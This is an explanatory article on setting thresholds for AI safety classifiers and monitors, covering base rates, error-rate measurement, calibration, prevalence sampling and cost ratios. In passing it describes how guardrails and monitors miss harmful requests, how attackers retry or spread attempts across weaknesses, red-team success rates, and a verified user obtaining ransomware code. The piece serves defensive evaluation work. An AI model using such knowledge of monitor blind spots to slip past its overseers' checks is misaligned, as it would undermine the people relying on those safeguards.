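# Setting safety classifier thresholds when the costs of errors cannot be quantified

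## What a threshold decides and why the costs are hard to state

A safety classifier is a program, usually a machine-learning model, that reads a request to an AI system, the system's answer or an action the system is about to take, and gives it a higher score the more it looks like something harmful. Somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system refuses, falls back to a less capable model or sends the item to a person for review. A classifier is called a guardrail if it acts before an item takes effect and a monitor if it flags items for later attention. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes guardrails that read the inputs and outputs of the company's more capable Claude models in real time and block information someone would need for a chemical or biological weapon.

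Choosing the threshold would be a routine calculation if the operator knew the cost of blocking a harmless item and the cost of letting a harmful one through. For AI guardrails and monitors, at least one of these costs is usually unknown. Operators still have to choose, since keeping the default setting is also a choice. Much of the useful thinking comes from fields where the problem arose earlier, such as medical diagnosis and computer security.

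### Scores and errors

Classifiers make mistakes because the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at every reading of 30 or more will alarm some healthy patients and miss some sick ones, and no other cutoff avoids both mistakes. Requests to a chatbot overlap in the same way, because a virologist's question about a pathogen can look a lot like a terrorist's.

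Each decision therefore has one of four outcomes. The classifier can correctly flag a harmful item (a true positive) or correctly pass a benign one (a true negative). It can also wrongly flag a benign item (a false positive) or wrongly pass a harmful one (a miss). *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, expresses these errors as two rates. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful items. The false alarm rate, more often called the false positive rate, is the number of false positives divided by the number of benign items. A false positive rate of 1% means that the classifier flags one benign item in a hundred, not that one flag in a hundred is wrong.

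Moving the threshold changes both rates at once, in opposite directions. Swets and colleagues give figures for mammography. If doctors follow up every woman whose estimated chance of cancer is at least 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they follow up at 2%, they find 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women. The second policy is the stricter threshold in the sense that AI developers tend to use, because it acts on more items. (Swets and colleagues use "strict" the other way round, for a threshold that flags fewer.)

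Language-model guardrails behave the same way. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter at a range of thresholds and found that stricter ones let the model answer fewer harmful prompts but made it refuse more legitimate ones. The size of this tradeoff depends on which harmful prompts are used in the test. The filter scored prompts from AdvBench, a widely used set, so high that almost none got through across a wide range of thresholds, so a developer who tested on AdvBench alone might conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

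The pair of error rates that a threshold produces is its operating point. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of benign items flagged for every possible threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the underlying idea to signal detection work during the Second World War and the plot itself to postwar radar research, from which psychologists adopted it. Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the curve, while a better classifier raises the whole curve.

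People often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The area equals the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen benign one. It is a fair measure of the classifier, but it doesn't help an operator choose a threshold. Summary figures can also hide how a classifier performs at the end of the curve where the operator has to work. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents a guard model that outputs scores so that users can choose their own cutoff. A DeepSeek model nearly ties with it on requests, 88.5% to 88.8%, when measured by F1, which combines the share of harmful items a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. But when both are set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and the DeepSeek model catches 46.6%.

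### One guardrail, three thresholds

Suppose a guardrail screens 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. The prevalence, or harmful share of traffic, is then one in 100,000. The operator is considering three thresholds.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | False positives a day | Harmful requests caught a day | Misses a day | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
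| Strict | 1% | 5% | about 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 | about 0.1% |
| Middle | 0.1% | 20% | about 1,000 | 8 | 2 | about 0.8% |
| Lenient | 0.01% | 50% | about 100 | 5 | 5 | about 4.8% |

The numbers are invented, but the false positive rates are realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a guardrail that refuses 0.05% of production traffic, a rate between those in the lenient and middle rows. The previous generation's 0.38% refusal rate and the computing power it needed limited how widely the developers could deploy it.

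At the middle threshold, the classifier catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only one benign request in a thousand, yet more than 99% of the requests it flags are harmless, as the last column shows. This is because there are 99,999 benign requests for every harmful one, so even a tiny fraction of the benign requests far outnumbers the harmful ones caught. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful while the classifier still catches five harmful requests a day, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.0005%, a twentieth of the rate at the lenient threshold.

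Stefan Axelsson made the point for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), with figures close to these: a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson worried about the people answering the alarms, because studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. This problem is most serious for monitors, because somebody has to read their flags. With a guardrail, there may be nobody reading the flags, and false positives affect the users whose requests are refused.

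A classifier whose alerts are mostly right at one prevalence can raise almost entirely false alerts at a lower one. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors on the action records of AI agents, 8.1% of them rogue. Its best monitor, a language model acting as judge, caught 95.4% of the rogue cases with a false positive rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alerts were right. A pattern-matching monitor caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the benign cases, and 91% of its alerts were false. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate. That may be true for some agents, but it is 8,100 times the prevalence in the running example. With the same error rates on that example's million daily requests, the better monitor would raise about 56,000 false alerts a day and catch nine or ten harmful requests, so roughly one alert in 5,900 would be true.

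The real prevalence of misuse is hard to determine, and it can be very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. After discovering this, the company had a Claude model rescreen the roughly 133 million exchanges from that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. However, contractors are not the general public, and the rescreening could have missed some misuse.

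Counting mistakes does not show which row is best. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, point out that the overall error rate weights each kind of mistake by the size of its group, and that it works poorly when one group is tiny or one mistake is much worse than the other. In the example, the strict threshold produces about 10,000 mistakes a day, the middle one about 1,000 and the lenient one about 105. Switching the guardrail off produces 10. Anyone who thinks the guardrail should stay on already believes that a miss is worse than a false positive, but must still decide how much worse. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one means refusing 9,000 more harmless requests a day to stop 1.5 more harmful ones. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing on how values enter scientific judgement, argue that setting a threshold requires both value judgements of this kind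 and base-rate information.

### Why a cost may resist a number

Feng and colleagues remark that putting values on the two costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral", and that in most applications experts cannot easily supply them. For AI systems, the costs can be hard to value for at least four separate reasons, all of which can apply to the same threshold: the consequences of an error may be unknown, rare disasters may dominate the average, the goods at stake may have no common measure, or the people affected may disagree.

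In the clearest case, the consequences of an error are unknown. In a two-day trial, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unrestricted Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet, yet every participant's plan had critical failures. Anthropic concedes in its report that such results are hard to translate into help for a real attacker over a project of months. Nobody knows how skilled the attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory knowledge matters, and the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The harm from a single miss depends on these unknowns. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, in which case one answer that slips past the guardrail does little harm. But it admits that a single session might be enough, in which case the same slip could do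 great harm. More research could, in principle, reduce this kind of uncertainty.

The average cost of a miss is harder to estimate when it depends on events that almost never happen. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the effect of AI systems becoming good coaches for both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, with no further safeguards. The yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Such attacks would cause no epidemic in about 99 years out of 100, so the whole average comes from the remaining year. The 90% range around the 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. The lenient guardrail in the example would miss about 1,800 harmful requests a year. Even if none of them led to harm for a decade, which is quite possible,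 that record would be very weak evidence about the average cost of a miss.

Experts disagree about how likely extreme events are. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, quotes the company's estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. For novel weapons, Anthropic treats a chance of one in 50 per decade as the high end and cites other estimates as low as one in 20,000. Mowshowitz thinks even the high figure is too low, and would think so if AI were not a factor.

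Even someone who knew every consequence might have no way to add them up. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treats its false positives as an ethical question. The monitors in its tests flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the AI agent was about to decline anyway. In deployment, those users would have their sessions interrupted or read by a stranger, though no harm was coming. An operator can count the conversations reviewers open and perhaps the harmful acts they prevent, but neither these counts nor further measurement can determine how many private conversations a reviewer may open to prevent one harmful act.

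Finally, the people who bear the costs may each have a firm estimate and still disagree. Anthropic restricts some cybersecurity requests but gives wider access to professionals who verify their identity through a programme. Graham Helton, a security professional, complains about these blocks in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton found the vetting not very robust, could write ransomware with Claude Opus 4.7 once verified, and wonders whether the aim is safety or protection from lawsuits. For someone who tests defences for a living, a false positive means lost work, and the block seems to add little safety. A hospital that fears ransomware could reasonably decide that the same block is worthwhile. Neither has miscalculated, and an operator who sets a single cost favours one judgement over the other.

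### Three ways to proceed

Operators can choose a threshold without a full set of costs in three main ways. First, they can use a cost ratio: they judge how many false positives are as bad as one miss, without putting a value on either, and pick the threshold with the lowest expected cost. This works best when the consequences are unknown, because evidence can narrow the range of plausible ratios. If rare disasters keep that range wide, operators can use worst-case rules, which don't require an average. Second, they can set an error budget, which caps one error rate in advance, and then minimize the other. Operators then don't have to decide how much privacy to trade for safety, although somebody still has to defend the cap. Third, they can work through concrete scenarios that describe who sends a request, what the classifier does and what happens next. Scenarios give people who will never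 agree on a number something definite to argue about.

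## Measuring both error rates before choosing

All three approaches depend on knowing how often the classifier errs at each threshold. To measure this, the operator defines what counts as harmful, then collects a set of benign examples, which gives the false positive rate, and a set of harmful examples, which gives the miss rate. Finally, the operator estimates how much of the live traffic is harmful. The false positive rate is far easier to measure than the miss rate.

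### Defining harm

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that a classifier's policy on what counts as harmful is fixed in training and may differ from the policy of whoever deploys it. It adds that, because there is no agreed definition of safety, people in practice treat whatever the classifier flags as unsafe. An operator who labelled a test set that way would find no errors. Measuring the error rates requires labels from people who apply a written policy and haven't seen the classifier's output.

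Whether a block is a mistake can depend on the policy. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that keeps customer-facing AI agents to their jobs. The owner of each agent chooses, for example, whether a ride-booking assistant should refuse a harmless medical question. In the paper's tests, a generic guardrail caught 57.3% of off-topic requests and Uber's caught 93.5%. For an owner who is happy for the agent to answer off-topic questions, most of the additional blocks would be false positives.

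People applying the same policy also disagree. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) is a safety test for Southeast Asian languages, and four annotators labeled each item in one part of it. They disagreed more about cultural content, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family, than about generic topics. Items without a clear majority were labeled "sensitive". Because existing guard models only answer "safe" or "harmful", the researchers then counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. Either choice is defensible, but it determines whether a classifier's errors on these items are false positives or false negatives. An operator with many such items can calculate both error rates twice, counting the items first as safe and then as harmful, to see how much the rates depend on the definition.

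### Two unequal test sets

Benign examples are easy to get because nearly all traffic is benign. In the running example, where one request in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 5,000 requests has only about a 5% chance of containing any harmful ones. The operator can treat the whole sample as benign and count the flags, with hardly any labelling. This shortcut would fail at the 8.1% prevalence in *StepShield*. The first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper got the 0.38% refusal rate for Anthropic's earlier guardrail by measuring the increase in refusals on 5,000 random conversations. That increase was about 19 refusals, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.2% and 0.6%.

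The sample has to resemble the traffic the classifier will see. An average over all users can hide a group with a much higher error rate. For example, Anthropic's researchers noticed that one of their cheaper classifiers flagged benign scientific requests more often than the others did. Tasawong and colleagues found that guard models separated safe from harmful text less well in Southeast Asian languages than in English, by five or six points on a 100-point scale.

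Real examples of harmful requests are scarce, the operator may not have recognised the ones it received, and nobody wants a large collection of examples of the worst harms. Developers therefore use public benchmarks, synthetic examples and requests written by red teams. None of these is a random sample of what attackers will send, and attackers choose their requests to evade the classifier.

The choice of test examples can greatly change the measured error rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model on the public prompts, scored 91.0% on those and 33.8% on the new ones. With 145 prompts, the second figure has a margin of error of about eight points, too small to explain the 57-point gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B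 lost only 6.5 points. The public prompts were explicitly harmful and easy to match to a pattern, and a model may have learned those patterns in training. An operator who relied on Qwen3Guard's public score would have estimated a miss rate of around 9%, but the rate on the new prompts was probably closer to two-thirds.

### What a small sample can rule out

The harmful set is usually small as well as unrepresentative. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, reports that one model flagged 83.7% of 49 adversarial prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 benign ones. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 29% for the miss rate and from about 0.3% to 1.4% for the false positive rate. The upper end of the false positive interval is still about four times the lower end, but anyone could narrow it by drawing more benign prompts.

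A perfect test score also doesn't show that the true error rate is zero. Suppose a classifier catches all of 300 harmful examples. If its true miss rate is p and the examples are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is about 1%. One miss among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. More generally, the limit after n examples without an error is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Getting the limit down to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmful examples without a miss.

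The same rule applies to benign examples. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 benign requests, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, thirty times the rate at the lenient threshold in the running example. An operator can lower that limit to 0.01% by testing 30,000 requests from the logs, provided the classifier flags none of them. The operator can't do the same for the false negative rate, because no log contains 3,000 more questions from real bioterrorists.

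The limit also depends on the examples being independent. If the 300 harmful examples are 30 requests, each reworded ten times, and the classifier treats the rewordings alike, the set provides about as much information as 30 independent examples, and the limit is closer to 10%. Red-team collections often have this problem because people who find a promising idea try many versions of it.

Even a very large test sample can't measure errors on kinds of request that nobody thought to include. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write that red-teaming establishes "only the absence of attacks tried". They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, drew a boundary around the internal representations of known harmful examples, and calculated whether a classifier would flag every point inside it. All three would let some points through, despite scoring well on ordinary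 tests. This is limited evidence, because the researchers can't turn such a point back into text, and some of the gaps may correspond to nothing a person could write.

### Estimating prevalence

Many operators review only what the classifier flags, which leaves prevalence unknown. At the middle threshold in the running example, reviewers who read every flag would find about eight harmful requests a day. That result could come from ten harmful requests with a 20% miss rate or 80 with a 90% miss rate. User complaints don't show which is true either. TSPA's *Foundational Statistics for T&S Data*, a guide for people who moderate online platforms, warns that samples chosen for easy access are rarely representative, though they can give a quick sense of direction.

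The operator therefore has to look at unflagged traffic, where harmful items are rarer still. In the example, roughly 999,000 unflagged requests include two harmful ones, and a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain neither. By the rule of three, finding none in that sample would be consistent with up to 300 missed requests a day, or a miss rate of up to 97%.

Stratified sampling gives a more precise estimate of missed harm from the same amount of reading. The operator sorts unflagged items into bands by score and reads a random sample from each, taking more from the bands where harm is more likely. The operator then multiplies the harmful share of each sample by the size of its band and adds the results to estimate the total for all unflagged traffic. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, stress that this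 estimate is unbiased even if the classifier that makes the bands is poor, because people supply the labels. With a poor classifier, people have to read more items to reach the same precision.

Researchers tested stratified sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites, with a simple keyword filter as the moderation system. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The best stratified designs halved the number of comments that had to be read to find this out. In six Reddit communities, the reduction ranged from 15% to 42%. However, between 1.5% and 7% of the remaining comments in those communities broke the rules, and reviewers still needed samples of roughly 1,000 to 5,000. For the same relative precision on the example's unflagged traffic, a simple random sample would need about 48 million requests, and no plausible reduction from stratification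 would make that few enough to review.

Stratification helps most with finding harmful requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests contain, on average, 1.5 of the two daily misses. A reviewer would find one harmful request in about 6,700 there, compared with one in 500,000 among all unflagged requests. The other misses, averaging one every two days, are spread among the 989,000 lower-scoring requests and are the harmful requests that the classifier scored lowest.

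*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily version of this method at Pinterest. The system is more likely to pick items with more views and higher risk scores, and it weights each item by the inverse of its chance of being picked. At the same labelling budget, this way of sampling raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. A language model does most of the labelling, which makes large samples cheap but introduces its own errors.

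Those errors can swamp a rare harm, just as false positives outnumber a guardrail's correct flags. A formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction can remove the bias:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the labeller's false positive rate and r is the share of harmful items it catches. If f is 0.1% and r is 90%, the labeller would mark 100.9 items per 100,000 as harmful at the running example's prevalence, and the formula would correctly return 1 per 100,000. But the formula would return about 12 per 100,000 if the operator believed f was 0.09%, and a negative number if the operator believed it was 0.11%. For very rare harms it is safer to have people reread everything the labeller marks, much as Anthropic's staff read the 62 transcripts left over from the rescreened contractor chats. Even then, the count leaves out any harmful item that the labeller also missed.

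### From requests to attackers

Someone whose request is refused can try again. If attempts are independent, a classifier with a miss rate of 20% lets through at least one of ten with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. At a miss rate of 5%, the probability is about 40%. In the running example, the strict threshold is therefore a quarter as likely as the middle one to miss a single harmful request, but about half as likely to miss at least one in ten attempts.

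Real attempts are seldom independent. The table shows four patterns that would all give a measured miss rate of 20% per request.

| How the ten attempts are related | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| All ten succeed or all ten fail | 20% |
| Half of attackers succeed on 40% of attempts, the other half never | about 50% |
| Every attempt is independent | about 89% |
| Exactly two of each attacker's ten attempts succeed | 100% |

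Positive correlation, as in the first two rows, protects against most attackers because repeating a failed request gains them little. But attackers who get through once can keep getting through. The last row shows what happens when attackers spread their attempts over different weaknesses. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than any row shows, since the miss rate then rises with every attempt. The operator can't distinguish these patterns with a test set of single requests, and so needs records of each person's full series of attempts.

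The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. If attempts were independent, someone who needs 20 answers at a miss rate of 20% would make about 100 requests on average, and about 80 of them would raise flags. A guardrail that judges each request alone would eventually let this person get all 20 answers, while a monitor that counts flags by account would give plenty of warning.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the best public figures on sustained attempts. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An earlier two-stage version had five in 569,000 attempts. The final system's rate is lower, but the difference could easily be luck, because at the earlier system's rate 198,000 attempts would turn up one vulnerability or none almost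 half the time. One in 198,000 is also not a miss rate, because the red-teamers were refining their ideas as they went and the successful method took about 30 hours to find. Once someone has found such a method, others can reuse it, and their attempts will succeed too.

### Ranking and probability

A classifier can rank items well even if its scores are not calibrated probabilities. Scores are calibrated if they match the observed rate of harm, so that, for example, 90% of items scoring 0.9 are harmful. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking and the ROC curve unchanged. An operator can set a threshold from measured error rates using only the ranking, but needs calibration to read a score as the chance of harm and weigh that chance against costs.

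The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) calculate it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. They tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found them generally overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points on prompts and 11.4 on responses.

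Some newer models do much better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an error of 8.75 points for their guard model and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard with an error of 4.3 points, which a simple rescaling of the scores reduces to 1.5. By contrast, a guard in the same paper that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room to choose a threshold. When held to a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful responses.

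Good calibration often disappears when the input changes. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of Qwen3Guard and found calibration errors of 2 to 9 points on standard prompts and responses, but 39 to 49 points on records of AI agents' actions and on policies written by users. Every public guardrail in the comparison had an error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. Training on several versions of the same case reduced the model's errors on those formats to between 6 and 10 points. *CorrectGuard* (2026) found a similar problem in models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is right. On unfamiliar datasets, these models ranked verdicts well, but even the best had a calibration error of about 20 points.

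Even a score that is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark will be wrong in deployment if prevalence differs. Lek and colleagues convert their model's score to a probability by assuming that safe and harmful items are equally common. Under that assumption, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the item is harmful. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of about one in 11,000. The operator can correct for this, but only with a reasonably accurate estimate of prevalence. Measuring calibration error on live traffic is not a substitute for that estimate, because benign requests dominate the average. In the running example, a classifier that called every request safe with complete confidence would have a calibration error of only 0.001 percentage points.

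### From the test set to live traffic

Error rates can also change after the operator measures them. Anthropic set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but one system refused 0.073% of live traffic and another refused 0.038%. These lower rates did not harm users, but live refusal rates could also turn out higher than the measured ones.

Updating the underlying model can cause much larger changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In 18 tests, they set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts and then replaced the model with an updated one. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At the example's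 traffic, that would mean about 150,000 wrongly flagged requests a day instead of 10,000. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a probe ranks prompts, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test, so an operator who checked only that measure would have missed the changes in the false positive rate.

Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored benign prompts, which took no new labels, and the false positive rate returned to its target in all nine tests of the study's first phase. To find out how the update changed the miss rate, the operator needs labelled harmful prompts, so all the problems of the harmful test set return.

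Shadow deployment measures the false positive rate directly. The classifier scores live traffic and records what it would have done, but takes no action. Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate came from running its final Constitutional Classifiers system this way for a month. If prevalence were one in 100,000, harmful requests could make up at most a fiftieth of those refusals, so the refusal rate would be almost the same as the false positive rate. Uber's guardrail also starts in shadow mode, and its developers use the results to add legitimate kinds of request missing from their first list of permitted topics.

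A shadow run can expose mistakes that nobody thought to test for. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI agent's monitor that looked for suspiciously repetitive text. On its first day in shadow mode, it flagged star ratings that about ten content sources repeated legitimately, and it would have raised the same alarm every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without another alarm. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about one day in nine.

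A month of running the classifier without blocking anything provides much less information about misses than about false alarms, because nobody has labelled the requests it didn't flag. It also can't show how people will respond to being blocked. Attackers have no reason to change their requests until they are blocked, so the miss rate may rise once enforcement begins.

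## Deriving a threshold from a cost ratio

Once an operator has measured the error rates and estimated the prevalence, the cost ratio R determines the threshold. R is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false positive (a wrong refusal), so an operator who sets R at 1,000 regards one miss as exactly as bad as 1,000 false positives.

### The rule for a single item

Suppose an item with a given score has a probability p of being harmful. If the operator flags it, there is a 1 − p chance of a false positive. If the operator lets it through, there is a chance p of a miss, which costs R times as much. Flagging is therefore cheaper when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

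flag if p > 1 / (1 + R)

If the cost ratio R is 1, the cutoff is 50%. If R is 99, the cutoff is 1%, and if R is 1,000, it is about 0.1%. At that last cutoff, the operator would refuse a request that was 99.8% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank, which can reasonably decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

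The rule comes from statistical decision theory. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, trace the general framework to Abraham Wald in 1942. Elkan set out the machine learning version and showed why a single ratio is enough. Each of the four outcomes has a cost, but multiplying all four costs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the best decision.

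Both costs in R are differences between outcomes. The cost of a miss is how much worse it is to pass a harmful item than to block it, and the cost of a false positive is how much worse it is to refuse a benign item than to answer it. Kaivanto and Steel take figures from a study of lead poisoning, where a missed case cost $6,159, a detected case $4,361, a false alarm $168 and a correct all-clear $63. The differences are $1,798 for a miss and $105 for a false positive, a ratio of about 17. Dividing the full cost of a missed case by that of a false alarm gives 37, which is too high because treatment doesn't undo all the damage. The same correction can be much larger for a guardrail. If an attacker who is refused would find the answer in a textbook, the cost of a miss is small, however terrible the attack.

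### The same rule on the ROC curve

The rule has an equivalent form that separates the classifier's evidence from the prevalence. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more common that score is among harmful items than among benign ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is harmful are the odds before anyone saw the score multiplied by this ratio. The operator should therefore flag an item if:

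likelihood ratio > [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] / R

In the running example, one request in 100,000 is harmful, so the right-hand side is 99,999 divided by R. If R is 1,000, a score has to be about 100 times as common among harmful requests as among benign ones to justify a refusal.

The likelihood ratio at a given score is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The slope measures how much the true positive rate rises per unit increase in the false positive rate when the threshold is made slightly stricter. The curve usually starts steep and flattens out, and the best operating point is where its slope has fallen to the value on the right-hand side of the formula.

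### Break-even ratios in the running example

The operator has only three thresholds to choose from, so they can add up the costs of each instead of using the slope. The table shows each threshold's daily cost in units of one false positive, based on the example's 10 harmful requests a day.

| R | Guardrail off | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 10,050 |
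| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 3,000 | 10,500 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 50,100 | 21,000 | 15,000 |

A different threshold is best in each row. Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one adds 900 false positives and prevents three misses, so the two are equally good when R is 900 / 3, or 300. Moving from the middle one to the strict one adds 9,000 false positives and prevents 1.5 misses, so those two are equally good when R is 6,000. Of the three thresholds, the lenient one is best for R below 300, the middle one from 300 to 6,000, and the strict one above 6,000.

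If R is below 20, the operator would do better without the guardrail. Once R passes about 2 million, refusing every request has the lowest calculated cost. A strict guardrail can also be worse than none. When R is 1,000, for example, the strict threshold costs 10,500 a day, compared with 10,000 for no guardrail.

Prevalence matters as much as R. If 100 requests a day were harmful instead of 10, each threshold would miss ten times as many, while the false positives would hardly change, so the break-even ratios would fall to 30 and 600. An operator whose R stayed at 1,000 should then move from the middle threshold to the strict one. If only one request a day were harmful, the break-even ratios would be 3,000 and 60,000, and the same operator should choose the lenient threshold. At the 8.1% prevalence in *StepShield*, the strict threshold would be best for any R above about 0.7.

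Kaivanto and Steel show the same effect in tuberculosis testing. They take a cost ratio of 400 from a 1971 American study and apply it to a hypothetical test in three places. At the American prevalence of 0.05%, the best threshold flags 1.6% of healthy people and finds 14% of the sick. In Romania, where prevalence was about 0.12%, those rates rise to 10% and 40%. In Zambia's Lusaka province, where prevalence was 0.87%, they rise to 78% and 96%. A medical service in Lusaka that accepted the same cost ratio but copied the American threshold would find only 14% of the sick instead of 96%.

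### The ratio behind an existing threshold

An operator can also work backwards from a chosen threshold to the range of R it implies. Anyone who chooses the middle threshold in the example and believes the prevalence estimate is acting as if R lies between 300 and 6,000. With more thresholds to choose from, the implied range would be narrower.

This is a useful check on default settings. Tasawong and colleagues note that developers of guard models usually set the threshold at 0.5. If the score were a true probability of harm in live traffic, that threshold would imply an R of 1, so letting through a request for a bioweapon recipe would be only as bad as refusing a student's homework question. But if the score assumes equal numbers of harmful and benign items, as Lek and colleagues' score does, a score of 0.5 means only a one in 100,000 chance of harm at the example's prevalence, so the threshold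 implies an R of about 100,000. An operator who keeps the default without knowing which case applies doesn't know how it weighs missed harm against wrongful refusals.

Kaivanto and Steel describe the implied ratio as the value judgement that would justify a threshold, which may have nothing to do with why people adopted it. They examine the convention in many sciences of accepting a 5% false positive rate. For a fairly good test of hypotheses that are as likely to be true as false, that convention makes sense only if a false positive is about 3.6 times as bad as a miss. If ten hypotheses are false for every true one, the ratio drops to about 0.36, so a miss is the worse error. Researchers who use the 5% rule in both situations probably do so out of habit.

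However, some value judgement is unavoidable, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

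One objection is that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner replies that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct, so the same problem arises. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion on other grounds. The dispute matters less for a safety classifier, because an operator who blocks requests can't claim to have made no value judgement, even if a developer who publishes only scores might. CREATE (2022), a research centre that applied the same mathematics to aviation security, calls the choice of an acceptable tradeoff "an inherently subjective value judgment".

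### What the method offers

Stating R lets us check whether an operator's decisions are consistent. Suppose two guardrails, one for cyberattacks and one for chemical weapons, both have the error rates and prevalence of the running example. An operator who uses the middle threshold for cyberattacks and the lenient one for chemical weapons is treating a missed cyberattack as the worse error. That could be right, but most people would want the operator to explain why.

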